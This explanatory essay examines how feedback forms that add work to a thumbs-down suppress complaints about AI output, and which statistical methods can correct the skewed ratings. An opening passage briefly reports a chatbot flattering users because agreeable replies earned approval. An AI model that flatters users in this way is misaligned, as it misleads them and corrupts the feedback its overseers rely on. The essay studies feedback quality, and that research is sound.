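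OpenAI's explanation is that some users liked the agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't blame the feedback form or say what users had to do after a thumbs-down. In the threshold model, flattery raises *u*, the quality the user perceives, whatever the value of *c*, so those users would have pressed thumbs-up even if thumbs-down had taken a single click. A form might also have deterred people who found the flattery irritating but couldn't say what was wrong with it. OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether this happened.

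## How can an interface collect reasons without making disapproval dearer?

Removing the form is the surest way to stop it from deterring complaints, but the developer then loses the users' reasons. A developer who sees only a thumbs-down on the parking answer knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. A note that the argument would weaken the user's case supplies that detail. Some training methods depend on such notes. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), coding agents that build websites and apps learn from repairs to their finished work, and detailed feedback guides those repairs.

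Developers can collect reasons without making a thumbs-down slower to give than a thumbs-up. They can ask for reasons later, ask someone else, ask about approvals too, or pay raters for their time. Raters can evade most of these methods, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Asking once the verdicts are in

A team can have raters judge a batch of, say, 20 answers before asking why they rejected some of them. Survey researchers call this the grouped format. After one batch, a rater knows that each rejection means more work and may reject fewer answers in the next, although Bach and Eckman found no such decline between monthly surveys.

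Grouping has also failed in a task closer to annotation. Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, in *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, showed people 40 photos of buildings in Haiti and asked whether they could see a beam, a column, a slab and a wall, and whether each was damaged. The researchers expected more yeses in the grouped version, but people reported an average of 68.7 visible elements when the questions were grouped and 87.1 when they were interleafed. These results are preliminary, and only 282 of 714 participants completed the task, so one version may have driven away more impatient people than the other. In the project's survey about shopping and leisure, the expected effect appeared only among Mechanical Turk workers, and a poster by Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, reports no significant effect.

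Asking for reasons later can also make the answers worse. In *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, Hadler (2025) asked 2,184 people in Germany to rate their life, relationship and health, and then to say which aspects they had been thinking of. Some got this follow-up question straight after each rating, others only after all three ratings and ten unrelated questions. The delayed group took 1.5 to 3 seconds longer to start answering, although the page repeated the question and their own rating. Among people who typed their reasons for the life rating, 25 per cent of answers were unusable in the delayed group, compared with 20 per cent in the other group.

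The late group also seems to have taken some reasons from a question they answered after giving their rating. When people typed what they had considered in rating their life, 16 per cent of those asked immediately mentioned their relationship, compared with 26 per cent of those asked after they had also answered a question about it. Similarly, a rater who explains a rejection twenty answers later could cite a fault she has just seen in a different answer.

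Other people in the experiment ticked reasons on a list, which took about 7 seconds, compared with 16 to 22 for typing. At most 4 per cent of their answers were unusable, and the delay no longer affected how often they mentioned their relationship. But a list also suggests reasons to people. Nearly half ticked their relationship, about three times as many as typed it when asked immediately.

### Handing the explanation to someone else

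Beck and colleagues recommend splitting the emissions task between two groups. One group only judges whether the AI's figure is right, so rejecting a figure takes a single click. The other group corrects the flagged figures.

Their experiment already tests half of this arrangement, because the workers who didn't have to type corrections were doing the first group's job. They rejected more figures, including more correct ones, and were no more accurate overall. The benefit would therefore depend on the second group clearing figures that the first had flagged by mistake. The developer would also have to send the second group some of the figures the first had accepted, because otherwise nobody would check those for missed errors.

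If the first group rejects 200 of 1,000 outputs, the second group must read those 200 from scratch. If its members can return an output as "correct after all" with one click, they also have a shortcut, because they avoid having to correct it.

*PolERo* (2026), a dataset on how Romanian politicians evade questions, used a limited version of this division of labour. Annotators could mark an item as borderline, and an expert then chose the label or removed the item. With this option, annotators don't have to guess, but tired annotators can also use it to avoid deciding.

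Having a second reader explain the first rater's disapproval works for errors that anyone can find in the text. The second reader can look up the right emissions figure, for example, but can only guess why the first rater found a joke flat.

### Asking about approvals too

If an interface requires a reason for both approval and disapproval, approving no longer saves raters any writing. In Tao and colleagues' study, students accepted far fewer flawed AI suggestions under this rule, and in McDonnell and colleagues' study, it made workers more accurate. However, the jam experiment suggests that requiring reasons could harm judgments of taste.

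Requiring a reason for every judgment makes raters write a great deal more. If they reject one output in five, only one in five of their reasons describes a fault. Many will also write as little as they can. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of errors in labelled datasets, required crowdworkers to explain whichever of two labels they chose. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, often because the explanation was meaningless. Accepted submissions had taken three minutes on average, compared with two minutes and twenty seconds for all submissions. Some of the rejected workers would probably have been just as careless if they hadn't had to explain their choices, but their carelessness would have been harder to detect.

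Even when an interface asks for a reason for both verdicts, disapproval may take more work to justify, because "clear and correct" fits almost any good answer, whereas a complaint has to name a particular fault. A developer could reduce this difference by having raters click on the sentence that most influenced them, whatever their verdict. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes DxHF, a tool that would suit this approach. It breaks two competing answers into short factual claims, fades the less relevant ones and links those that deal with the same point. The rater then picks the better answer. The tool is meant to improve the choice itself, but raters can already select individual claims, so one more click could record which claim decided their choice.

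### Asking about a random few

In 1966 Howard Schuman proposed a method he called the random probe, which Hess and Singer describe in *The Role of Respondent Debriefing Questions in Questionnaire Development*. Each interviewer asked people to explain their answers to a few randomly selected questions. This produced some explanations for every question in the survey without making anyone explain much.

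Feedback software could select a tenth of the outputs before anyone judges them and require a reason for either verdict on those, so that a rater could not avoid giving a reason by approving. The software should ask for the reason only after it has saved her verdict. If she knew beforehand which outputs required a reason, she might judge them with special care, and her judgments of them would no longer be typical of her work.

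Asking a rater for a reason only when she rejects one of the selected outputs, and not when she approves one, reduces the extra effort of disapproval but doesn't remove it. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds and one rejection in ten requires it, this adds an average of 3 seconds to each rejection and nothing to approvals.

Asking for reasons on only a sample of outputs yields few reasons. If raters reject 200 of 1,000 outputs, a random tenth gives the developer about 20 reasons for rejection and 80 for approval. She can sample doubtful outputs at a higher rate, such as those on which two models disagree, as long as the selection doesn't depend on the rater's verdict. To represent all the outputs fairly, she would then count a reason ten times if its output had a one-in-ten chance of selection and twice if it had a one-in-two chance.

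Hess and Singer wonder whether people think follow-up questions mean somebody is checking up on them. If raters do, they may start to favour verdicts that are easy to defend.

### Saving the click before the form opens

A company can't make ordinary users write anything, but it can record their thumbs-down at the first click, as Microsoft does, and then offer a form they can close.

Even an optional box for reasons puts some people off. In *How Much is a Box?*, Luebker (2021) asked 22,306 visitors to a German salary comparison site whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. About a third saw only the question. Another third saw a small box beside it, inviting them to give reasons "in a few keywords", and the rest saw the same box on the next page.

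About 7 per cent of the visitors in the two groups with a comment box wrote something useful. Putting the box beside the question lost the site about 3.7 answers for every useful comment it gained. When the box was on the next page, the main loss was one extra visitor leaving for every five useful comments, and those visitors had already had the chance to answer. Developers who care most about getting answers should therefore show the box only after the user has clicked one.

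Visitors saw the box only once, so Luebker's experiment doesn't show whether people who see a pop-up repeatedly stop clicking thumbs-down. A small link under the reply would at least spare them from having to close a pop-up. Luebker's results may also not apply to longer forms. *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* (2023) compared three layouts for several boxes about the same question among 2,300 panel members and found none clearly better.

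In Luebker's study, phone users were more likely than computer users to leave a useful comment, though their comments were shorter. But the comment box also put off more phone users than computer users.

### Paying for the extra time

Piece rates can also compensate raters for a slow form. Take the rater from the first section who earns 20 cents an item, needs a minute for each, and spends another half-minute on each rejection. To keep her hourly earnings the same, the company must add

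20 cents × 30 seconds ÷ 60 seconds = 10 cents per rejection.

With a fixed supplement for typing a reason, a rater who takes 15 seconds would earn more per hour by rejecting, while one who needs a full minute would still lose money. The supplement would therefore push some raters towards disapproval and leave others leaning towards approval.

Under hourly pay without quotas or timers, raters don't lose money by taking time to write reasons. Typing is still tedious, though, and a rater who isn't looking forward to the next item may welcome a slow form. There is also no direct evidence that hourly pay helps. Beck and colleagues review research on other kinds of pay, in which bonuses for good work had mixed results and higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels. The bonus they tested themselves made no difference.

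### The quickest reason on the list

With any of these methods, a rater can still pick the reason that takes the least work, so each reason should lead to the same number of steps.

The order of the list matters too. Hess and Singer mention research showing that people who fill in forms by themselves choose the first option more often than they should. A developer can measure this by shuffling the list for each rater. With five reasons in random order, people who read them all will choose whichever is at the top 20 per cent of the time. Suppose they choose it 36 per cent of the time, and let *g* be the share of raters who take the top reason without reading further. Then

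*g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.20 = 0.36, so *g* = 0.20.

One reason in five would then be worthless for deciding what to repair.

The table shows how many reasons each method would yield from 1,000 outputs if raters reject 200 of them and nobody avoids giving a required reason. The estimate for the optional form uses the rate at which Luebker's visitors commented.

| Method | Reasons written | Reasons for rejection | Closest test |
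|---|---|---|---|
| Ask after all the verdicts | 200 | 200 | Surveys; image coding, with the opposite result |
| Have a second group explain | 200 | 200 | Emissions task, first group's work only |
| Require a reason for either verdict | 1,000 | 200 | AI writing suggestions; web search results |
| Require a reason for a random tenth | 100 | 20 | Surveys |
| Offer an optional form after either thumb | 70 | 14 | Survey on a salary website |
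| Keep the one-sided form but pay by the hour | 200 | 200 | None |

Only the emissions task and Tao and colleagues' classroom experiment involved judging AI output, and in the emissions task the researchers had planted that output. The other methods are borrowed from survey research or follow from the incentives. No published study appears to have compared them on language model feedback.

### Testing a form on real raters

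A team can test its own form without waiting for such a study. It should randomly assign raters to a version with or without the extra step and show both groups the same outputs. Each rater should stay with one version, since someone who has learned to avoid the form in one task may carry the habit into the next. The team should also count disapprovals as a share of the outputs shown, because a share of the ratings received would leave out people who skip a bad answer without rating it.

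Suppose raters disapprove of 20 per cent of outputs without the extra step, and the team wants to know whether the step lowers this to 17 per cent. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Here

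*n* = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1411) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,600.

A fall half as large, to 18.5 per cent, would take about 10,800 judgments in each group.

The formula assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. Some raters are strict and others lenient, so 50 judgments from one rater contain less information than one judgment from each of 50 raters. To allow for this, the team multiplies *n* by the design effect,

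1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of judgments per rater and ρ measures how alike one rater's judgments are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With 50 judgments each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and each group needs about 9,000 judgments from roughly 180 raters. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier work on similar tables. At that value, about 3,300 judgments in each group would be enough.

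Detecting a change in feedback from ordinary users takes far more data because they rate so few messages. BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-down to about 2 per cent of its messages. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent, proportionally the same as a fall from 20 to 17 per cent, takes about 32,000 messages in each group, even before adjusting for the design effect.

Tests that are too small tend to make forms look harmless. Luebker cites an experiment in which 18.4 per cent of people abandoned a questionnaire with many comment boxes and 13.0 per cent abandoned one with fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 120 people in each group, the experiment had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

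### Adding items with known answers

Comparing disapproval rates shows whether a form deters complaints, but not whether those complaints were justified. To test that, the team can mix in outputs that experts have already judged good or bad. Approving a known bad output is a miss, and rejecting a known good one is a false alarm. If the form raises the miss rate without changing the false alarm rate, it is suppressing justified complaints. If it lowers the false alarm rate without changing the miss rate, it is filtering out mistaken ones. Detecting a rise in misses from 30 to 40 per cent takes about 350 judgments of bad outputs in each group, again before allowing for the design effect.

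*PolERo* planted 60 wrong summaries among an AI model's summaries of politicians' answers. Annotators flagged 58 of the planted summaries and none of the model's own. They missed only 3 per cent of the planted errors, but with a sample of 60, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11 per cent. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than the model's own, so the unflagged summaries may all have been correct, or some may have contained subtler mistakes that annotators missed.

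Items with known answers can change raters' behaviour as well as measure it. A rater who could lose money by approving a bad answer has more reason to fill in the form. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a contract that pays annotators a base wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on known items. They show mathematically that annotators will put in just enough effort to pass. Because good annotators then stay close to the pass mark, luck still decides some bonuses even when there are many known items. They suggest using a few tens of these items, or up to a hundred.

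Two or three known bad items are too few to test a rater. If she falsely approves one bad output in ten, the chance that she approves at least one of two such items is only 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. With 30 items, it rises to 96 per cent. But an honest rater who overlooks one fault in twenty also has a 79 per cent chance of approving at least one of the 30. The team should therefore look at how often each rater misses faults, and not dismiss anyone for a single mistake.

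Liu and colleagues argue that good check items have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They tested the second point on 90 annotators, who each chose the safer AI answer in nine pairs. Each annotator's choices on two of the pairs determined whether they got a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the annotators, these two pairs looked like the others, while for the rest they contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

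| Check items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both checks passed | Accuracy, at least one check failed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The ordinary-looking pairs separated careful annotators from careless ones better, as the researchers had expected. That makes sense, because someone can obey an instruction without comparing the answers. But each version had only 45 people, and a single mistake among seven pairs lowers an annotator's score by 14 points, so the advantage could easily be chance. Either choice also took one click, so the experiment doesn't show whether known items stop raters from approving bad answers to avoid a form.

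Liu and colleagues find check items with little effort by taking the pairs for which a reward model predicts the better answer with the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, more than 90 per cent of the predictions in the most confident tenth matched the existing labels. They suggest that experts then remove any unsuitable pairs.

This method is risky for testing whether a form deters complaints. If the reward model learned from ratings collected with such a form, it may be confidently wrong about the faults that raters did not report. The pairs it ranks with high confidence are also likely to contain obvious errors, which raters can report in a few words. To test whether raters are leaving a misleading legal argument unreported, a developer needs an expert to choose or write some answers that contain one.

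## What can statistics recover once the skewed data are in?

A developer who discovers that her feedback form deterred complaints may already have a year of ratings. She can't collect them again, but she can try to correct them. To do that, she needs information that isn't in the ratings, and which information she needs depends on what the deterred raters did. If some approved outputs they disliked, she needs to know how often raters mislabel good and bad outputs. If others gave no rating, their disapprovals are missing from the data, and she needs to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond.

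### How many bad outputs did raters pass?

Suppose paid raters judge every output and reject 12 per cent. Check items with known answers show that they reject 60 per cent of bad outputs and pass 97 per cent of good ones. If *b* is the true share of bad outputs, then

0.12 = 0.60 × *b* + 0.03 × (1 − *b*)

*b* = (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ (0.60 − 0.03) = 15.8%.

Out of 1,000 outputs, 158 are bad. Raters reject 95 of those and approve the other 63, and they reject 25 good ones.

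Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now use it when language models grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. For these raters, the error changes direction when the share of bad outputs is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.40), or 7 per cent. Below that, they reject more outputs than are actually bad, even though they miss 40 per cent of the bad ones. A developer whose product rarely fails could therefore overestimate its failure rate even with a form that suppresses justified complaints.

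The corrected figure is uncertain because the error rates are also estimates. With 10,000 ratings, 100 known bad items and 100 known good ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of nearly 6 percentage points either side of 15.8. Almost all of that margin comes from the known items, so collecting more ratings would hardly narrow it. Errors measured on the good items have the larger effect. A one-point error in the rate of wrongly rejected good outputs moves the developer's estimate by about 1.5 points, while a one-point error in the catch rate moves it by only 0.3. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten items of each kind, and then adding more of whichever kind narrows the range faster.

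A form that strongly discourages raters from rejecting outputs can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the divisor is small. If raters caught only 10 per cent of bad outputs, the divisor would fall from 0.57 to 0.07, and a one-point change in the rejection rate would move the estimate by 14 points instead of 1.8. If they rejected good and bad outputs equally often, the divisor would be zero and no correction could help.

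The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a check set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

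With a one-sided feedback form, that assumption is doubtful, because some faults take more work to report than others. Suppose raters catch 80 per cent of the faults that are easy to describe and 30 per cent of the rest. If three faults in five are easy to describe, the overall catch rate is 60 per cent, as in the example. But a developer whose check items contain only obvious errors will measure 80 per cent and calculate

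(0.12 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 11.7%.

She would conclude that the raters had been slightly too harsh. The same problem arises if she reuses last year's error rates for a new model with subtler faults.

### Training on labels with lopsided errors

A corrected total doesn't tell a reward model which approvals were false. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore correct the loss, the penalty that a model pays during training when its prediction doesn't match a label. They assume that labels flip at random, at rates that may differ between the two classes. Let *m* be the chance that raters approve a bad output and *f* the chance that they reject a good one. L(good) is the penalty that the model's prediction would earn if the output were good, and L(bad) the penalty if it were bad. The corrected penalties are

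for an approval: [(1 − *m*) × L(good) − *f* × L(bad)] ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

for a disapproval: [(1 − *f*) × L(bad) − *m* × L(good)] ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*).

With *m* at 0.40 and *f* at 0.03, the penalty for a disapproval is 1.70 × L(bad) − 0.70 × L(good), and the penalty for an approval is 1.05 × L(good) − 0.05 × L(bad). A bad output gets a disapproval 60 per cent of the time and an approval 40 per cent. Weighted by those proportions, the two penalties average exactly L(bad), so the model learns, on average, as if every label were right. The divisor is again 0.57, and the smaller it gets, the more the penalties vary between examples.

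Natarajan and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that only reweights the two labels. For these error rates, each disapproval should count about 2.2 times as much as an approval. This weighting puts the line between probably good and probably bad in the right place, but it pulls scores towards that line. In a weighted logistic regression, an answer with a true 90 per cent chance of being good would score 83 per cent, and one with a 10 per cent chance would score 28 per cent.

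On an artificial dataset, both methods reached over 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels wrong. But the theory assumes that the error rates are known, and the researchers tuned them in their experiments. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in using such methods, because estimating the rates requires further assumptions, clean labels or several labels for each item.

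A single pair of error rates also can't describe a form that deters complaints about some answers more than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates both rates separately for each answer. Noisy ratings alone generally can't determine these rates, so the method also uses a small set of correct labels, 5 per cent of the training data in the main tests. A second model estimates the two rates for each noisy example and uses them to infer the likely true label. The method compares these inferred labels with the correct labels of similar prompts and answers, and adjusts the estimates until the two sets match as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with the corrected penalties described above.

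The table shows how well the reward models' scores matched correct labels on unseen answers. A perfect match gets 1, and a model that gave every answer the average score would get 0.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | Separate rates for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

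The gains are large, but the method in the middle column also treats the two kinds of error as equally common, so it isn't a fair test of using one well-chosen pair of rates. Pan and colleagues also added the errors themselves, basing their pattern on another model's predictions. On a real form, the faults that go unreported may be ones that hardly appear in the small set of correct labels, which would leave little or no data for estimating their error rates.

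### Why more raters can't reveal a bias they share

If several people judge each output, a developer can estimate their error rates without knowing the correct labels. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. It can begin by treating the majority verdict as correct and using it to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then re-estimates how likely each output is to be bad, giving reliable raters more influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With only two labels, each rater has one error rate for good outputs and another for bad ones. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that this is the same kind of noise Natarajan and colleagues assume.

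As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the method's key assumption is that raters' answers are independent given the true label, so if one rater misses a fault, the next is no more likely to miss it. The table shows what three raters would do with the 158 bad outputs from the earlier example if each catches 60 per cent.

| Raters who reject the output | Independent errors | All miss the same faults |
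|---|---|---|
| Three | 34 | 95 |
| Two | 68 | 0 |
| One | 46 | 0 |
| None | 10 | 63 |

When errors are independent, the raters disagree about 114 outputs, and those disagreements show that they miss many bad ones. When they all pass the same 63 bad outputs because those faults take a paragraph to explain, they agree on every output. The method would then estimate that the raters are perfect and that only 95 outputs are bad. Three perfect raters judging 95 bad outputs would have produced exactly the same data, so adding a hundred raters who use the same form wouldn't help.

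Real raters will fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

share accepted by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Two raters who each miss 40 per cent of bad outputs will both miss 16 per cent of them if their errors are independent, 28 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 40 per cent if the correlation is 1.

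Gorbett and colleagues studied AI models, so their measurements don't carry over directly to people, but they give a reason not to expect too much from a varied panel. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

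They also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They asked models separately about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

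A developer could try the same with raters by showing them, some time apart, two answers that give different deadlines for the same parking appeal. Anyone who approves both has approved at least one wrong answer. Raters who approve answers to avoid filling in a form would often approve both, so the check should work better on them than on people with a firm but mistaken belief. It wouldn't show whether a rater who approved both was avoiding the form or had failed to check the deadline.

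### Weighting the people who responded

When users stay silent, the usual remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people or conversations that rarely produce a rating. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies about coding and 1,000 about travel. Users rate 100 of the coding replies, 90 of them positively, but only 20 of the travel replies, 10 of them positively. The raw approval rate is 100 out of 120, or 83 per cent. Each coding rating stands for 10 replies and each travel rating for 50, so the weighted rate is

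(90 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 2,000 = 70%.

This is right if happy and unhappy users respond equally often within each topic. Imputation, which fills in each missing rating from similar conversations that have one, needs much the same assumption. If it fails, neither method helps, as the 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down on the travel replies show. All three of these situations would produce them:

| Travel replies that are good | Good replies that get a thumbs-up | Bad replies that get a thumbs-down |
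|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 5% |

Weighting by topic assumes the middle row is correct. A form that only unhappy users have to fill in makes the top row more plausible, while users' greater urge to complain makes the bottom row more plausible.

Without some such assumption, the ratings establish very little. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows that the tightest possible limits come from assuming first that everyone who gave no rating had the worst opinion, and then that they all had the best one. The gap between the limits grows in proportion to the share of missing ratings. By this reasoning, if users always pressed the thumb they meant, BlenderBot 3's ratings show only that they liked between 1.9 and 98.0 per cent of its messages.

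Selection models, such as Heckman's (1979), allow the decision to respond to depend on the unseen opinion. They describe a person's opinion and decision to respond together, with an assumption about how the two are linked, often that both follow bell curves. Researchers can then estimate what silent people think from the pattern among those who responded. But the data can't properly confirm the assumption, because it concerns people whose opinions nobody recorded, and Chen and colleagues warn that the estimate may mislead if the assumption is wrong. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states that, in comparisons between language models, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information if the preference itself affects whether it goes missing.

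### Two counts for three unknowns

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much such information helps. They took 20,000 AI answers already scored by GPT-4 and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which made the true share of good answers 62.5 per cent. They grouped the answers by topic, dropped the roughly half that fitted no group, and simulated which users would respond. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

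| Method | Estimated quality | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean of the ratings | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 37.9% | 24.6 |
| Bayesian, happy and unhappy users respond equally within a topic | 36.4% | 26.1 |
| Bayesian, two response rates shared by all topics | 84.7% | 22.2 |
| Bayesian, two response rates for each topic, little outside knowledge | 30.0% | 32.5 |
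| Bayesian, the same with outside knowledge of response rates | 54.8% | 7.7 |

(A Bayesian model combines the data with prior expectations, which may be vague or specific.)

Only the last model came close. The data for each topic contain two useful counts, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, but the model has three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. More elaborate models don't add a third count. The last model instead added the expectations that about 7 per cent of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond.

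How well a model predicts the ratings doesn't show whether its estimate of quality is right. The model that assumed equal response rates predicted the ratings almost as well as the successful one, though its quality estimate was 26 points off. In 50 repetitions, its 95 per cent ranges were typically about 6 points wide and never contained the true value. The successful model's ranges always contained it, but they were typically 40 points wide.

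The outside knowledge also suited the simulation, which drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2 and 12 per cent, averaging 7. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the raw mean was only 2.5 points off, but the successful model was 12.5 points off because it corrected for a bias that was no longer there.

They suggest setting these expectations from a product's overall feedback counts, on the provisional assumption that half of the replies are good. If 5 per cent of replies get a thumbs-up and 10 per cent a thumbs-down, the developer would expect dissatisfied users to respond twice as often. They argue that this isn't circular, because the expectations are loose enough to allow for other levels of quality. But if *k* is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to respond, the counts imply

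share of good replies = *k* ÷ (*k* + thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up).

Setting *k* equal to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up gives an estimate of 50 per cent, whatever the counts are. In the full model, differences between topics may move the estimate somewhat, but a developer who uses this shortcut gets a result that largely reflects her own assumption.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that response rates from one product can be reused for later versions as long as the feedback interface stays the same. So a developer who adds a reason menu to thumbs-down has to estimate the rates again. The simulation included only honest responses, and false approvals would add another unknown.

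### Signals that need no thumbs

Some developers avoid the form by learning from behaviour such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a copy as proof that the user liked the answer, but leaves open whether she liked an answer she didn't copy. One model estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, and another estimates the chance that she would copy an answer she liked. Suppose these are 60 and 30 per cent. She then likes and copies the answer 18 per cent of the time, and likes it without copying it 42 per cent of the time. Since 82 per cent of answers go uncopied, the method gives an uncopied answer a 42 ÷ 82, or 51 per cent, chance of having been liked. It uses these probabilities to update both models, then repeats the process.

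The researchers hid many of the positive labels in three existing datasets and tried to recover them. Their reward models scored 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79 on the scale used in the CleanRM table, while models that treated every missing reaction as a dislike scored 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55. A language model trained with the better reward model also gave safe answers more often, and its score on one safety test rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

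These results depend on conditions that real feedback may not meet. The mathematics assumes that, for a given answer, a user's inclination to act doesn't depend on whether she likes it. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that the hidden groups have been estimated correctly, which copying alone can't ensure. A copying rate of 18 per cent could come from a 30 per cent chance of liking an answer and a 60 per cent chance of acting, or from the reverse. By the researchers' description, their simulation hid positive labels at random, so it didn't test what happens when users rarely copy certain kinds of answer they like, such as jokes. Copying is also a poor substitute for complaints when the aim is to learn why people dislike an answer.

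### What the silent users' conversations reveal

Chen and colleagues use a language model to infer a user's opinion from the conversation, which is available even when the user gives no rating. The inference can be inaccurate, as long as it is related to the user's actual opinion and, among users with the same opinion, unrelated to whether they gave a rating.

Suppose the language model marks a problem as unresolved in 20 per cent of the conversations that got a thumbs-up and 80 per cent of those that got a thumbs-down. Among silent users it does so in 35 per cent. If *x* is the share of silent users who are unhappy, then

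0.35 = 0.80 × *x* + 0.20 × (1 − *x*), so *x* = 25%.

This again applies Rogan and Gladen's correction, using the rated conversations as check items. When ratings have more than two levels, a simple reading like this one usually gives a range instead of a single figure. In tests on real customer-service conversations with simulated gaps in the ratings, such readings made the range about 89 per cent narrower. The middle of the range had about 41 per cent less error than estimates from older methods.

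Chen and colleagues advise asking the language model about the outcome, such as whether the user's problem was solved, rather than about the user's personality or habits, which may affect their willingness to rate. The developer can't check the key assumption from the data, but can calculate how much the result would change if that assumption were somewhat wrong.

She has reason to worry about the feedback form, because users who encounter easily described faults are more likely to complete it, and a language model probably spots those faults more easily too. If the model marks only 50 per cent of the silent unhappy users' conversations as unresolved, instead of 80, *x* is 50 per cent, twice the estimate. False approvals would also spoil the comparison, because some conversations with a thumbs-up would belong to unhappy users.

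### Judging a random sample

The simplest way to get the missing number is to have experts judge a random sample of all replies, including those nobody rated. If 62.5 per cent of 400 such replies are good, the margin of error is just under 5 points, compared with about 17 for the best model in Morandi and Viswanathan's main test. The sample also makes the old ratings more useful. If it shows that 80 per cent of the 1,000 travel replies are good, the 10 thumbs-up came from 800 good replies and the 10 thumbs-down from 200 bad ones, so the response rates are 1.25 and 5 per cent. The developer can apply those rates to other months until the form, the users or the typical faults change.

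When paid raters have already judged everything, it is more efficient to sample their approvals and rejections separately. In the example with 12 per cent rejections, about 79 per cent of the rejected outputs and 7 per cent of the approved ones are really bad, so

0.12 × 0.79 + 0.88 × 0.07 ≈ 16%.

If experts rechecked 100 rejections and 400 approvals, they would estimate this share to within about 2.4 percentage points. Rechecking 500 outputs chosen at random from the whole set would estimate it to within 3.2. The calculation doesn't assume that raters catch every kind of fault equally often. But the rechecked approvals would contain only about 29 bad outputs, too few to train a reward model on the faults that raters let through.

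The experts need a form that asks for as much justification for approval as for disapproval, or their judgments may have the same bias. They also judge quality, which doesn't always match the user's opinion. To learn users' opinions, a developer would have to ask a random sample of them, and some wouldn't answer. If 30 per cent didn't answer, Chen and colleagues' limits would still be 30 points apart, though that is much closer than the 96 points for BlenderBot 3.

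### Varying the form at random

If a developer tests the follow-up form on a random half of users, the thumbs-up counts can show what became of the complaints it deters. Suppose each half receives 100,000 replies:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| No form | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Form after a thumbs-down | 3,400 | 2,400 |

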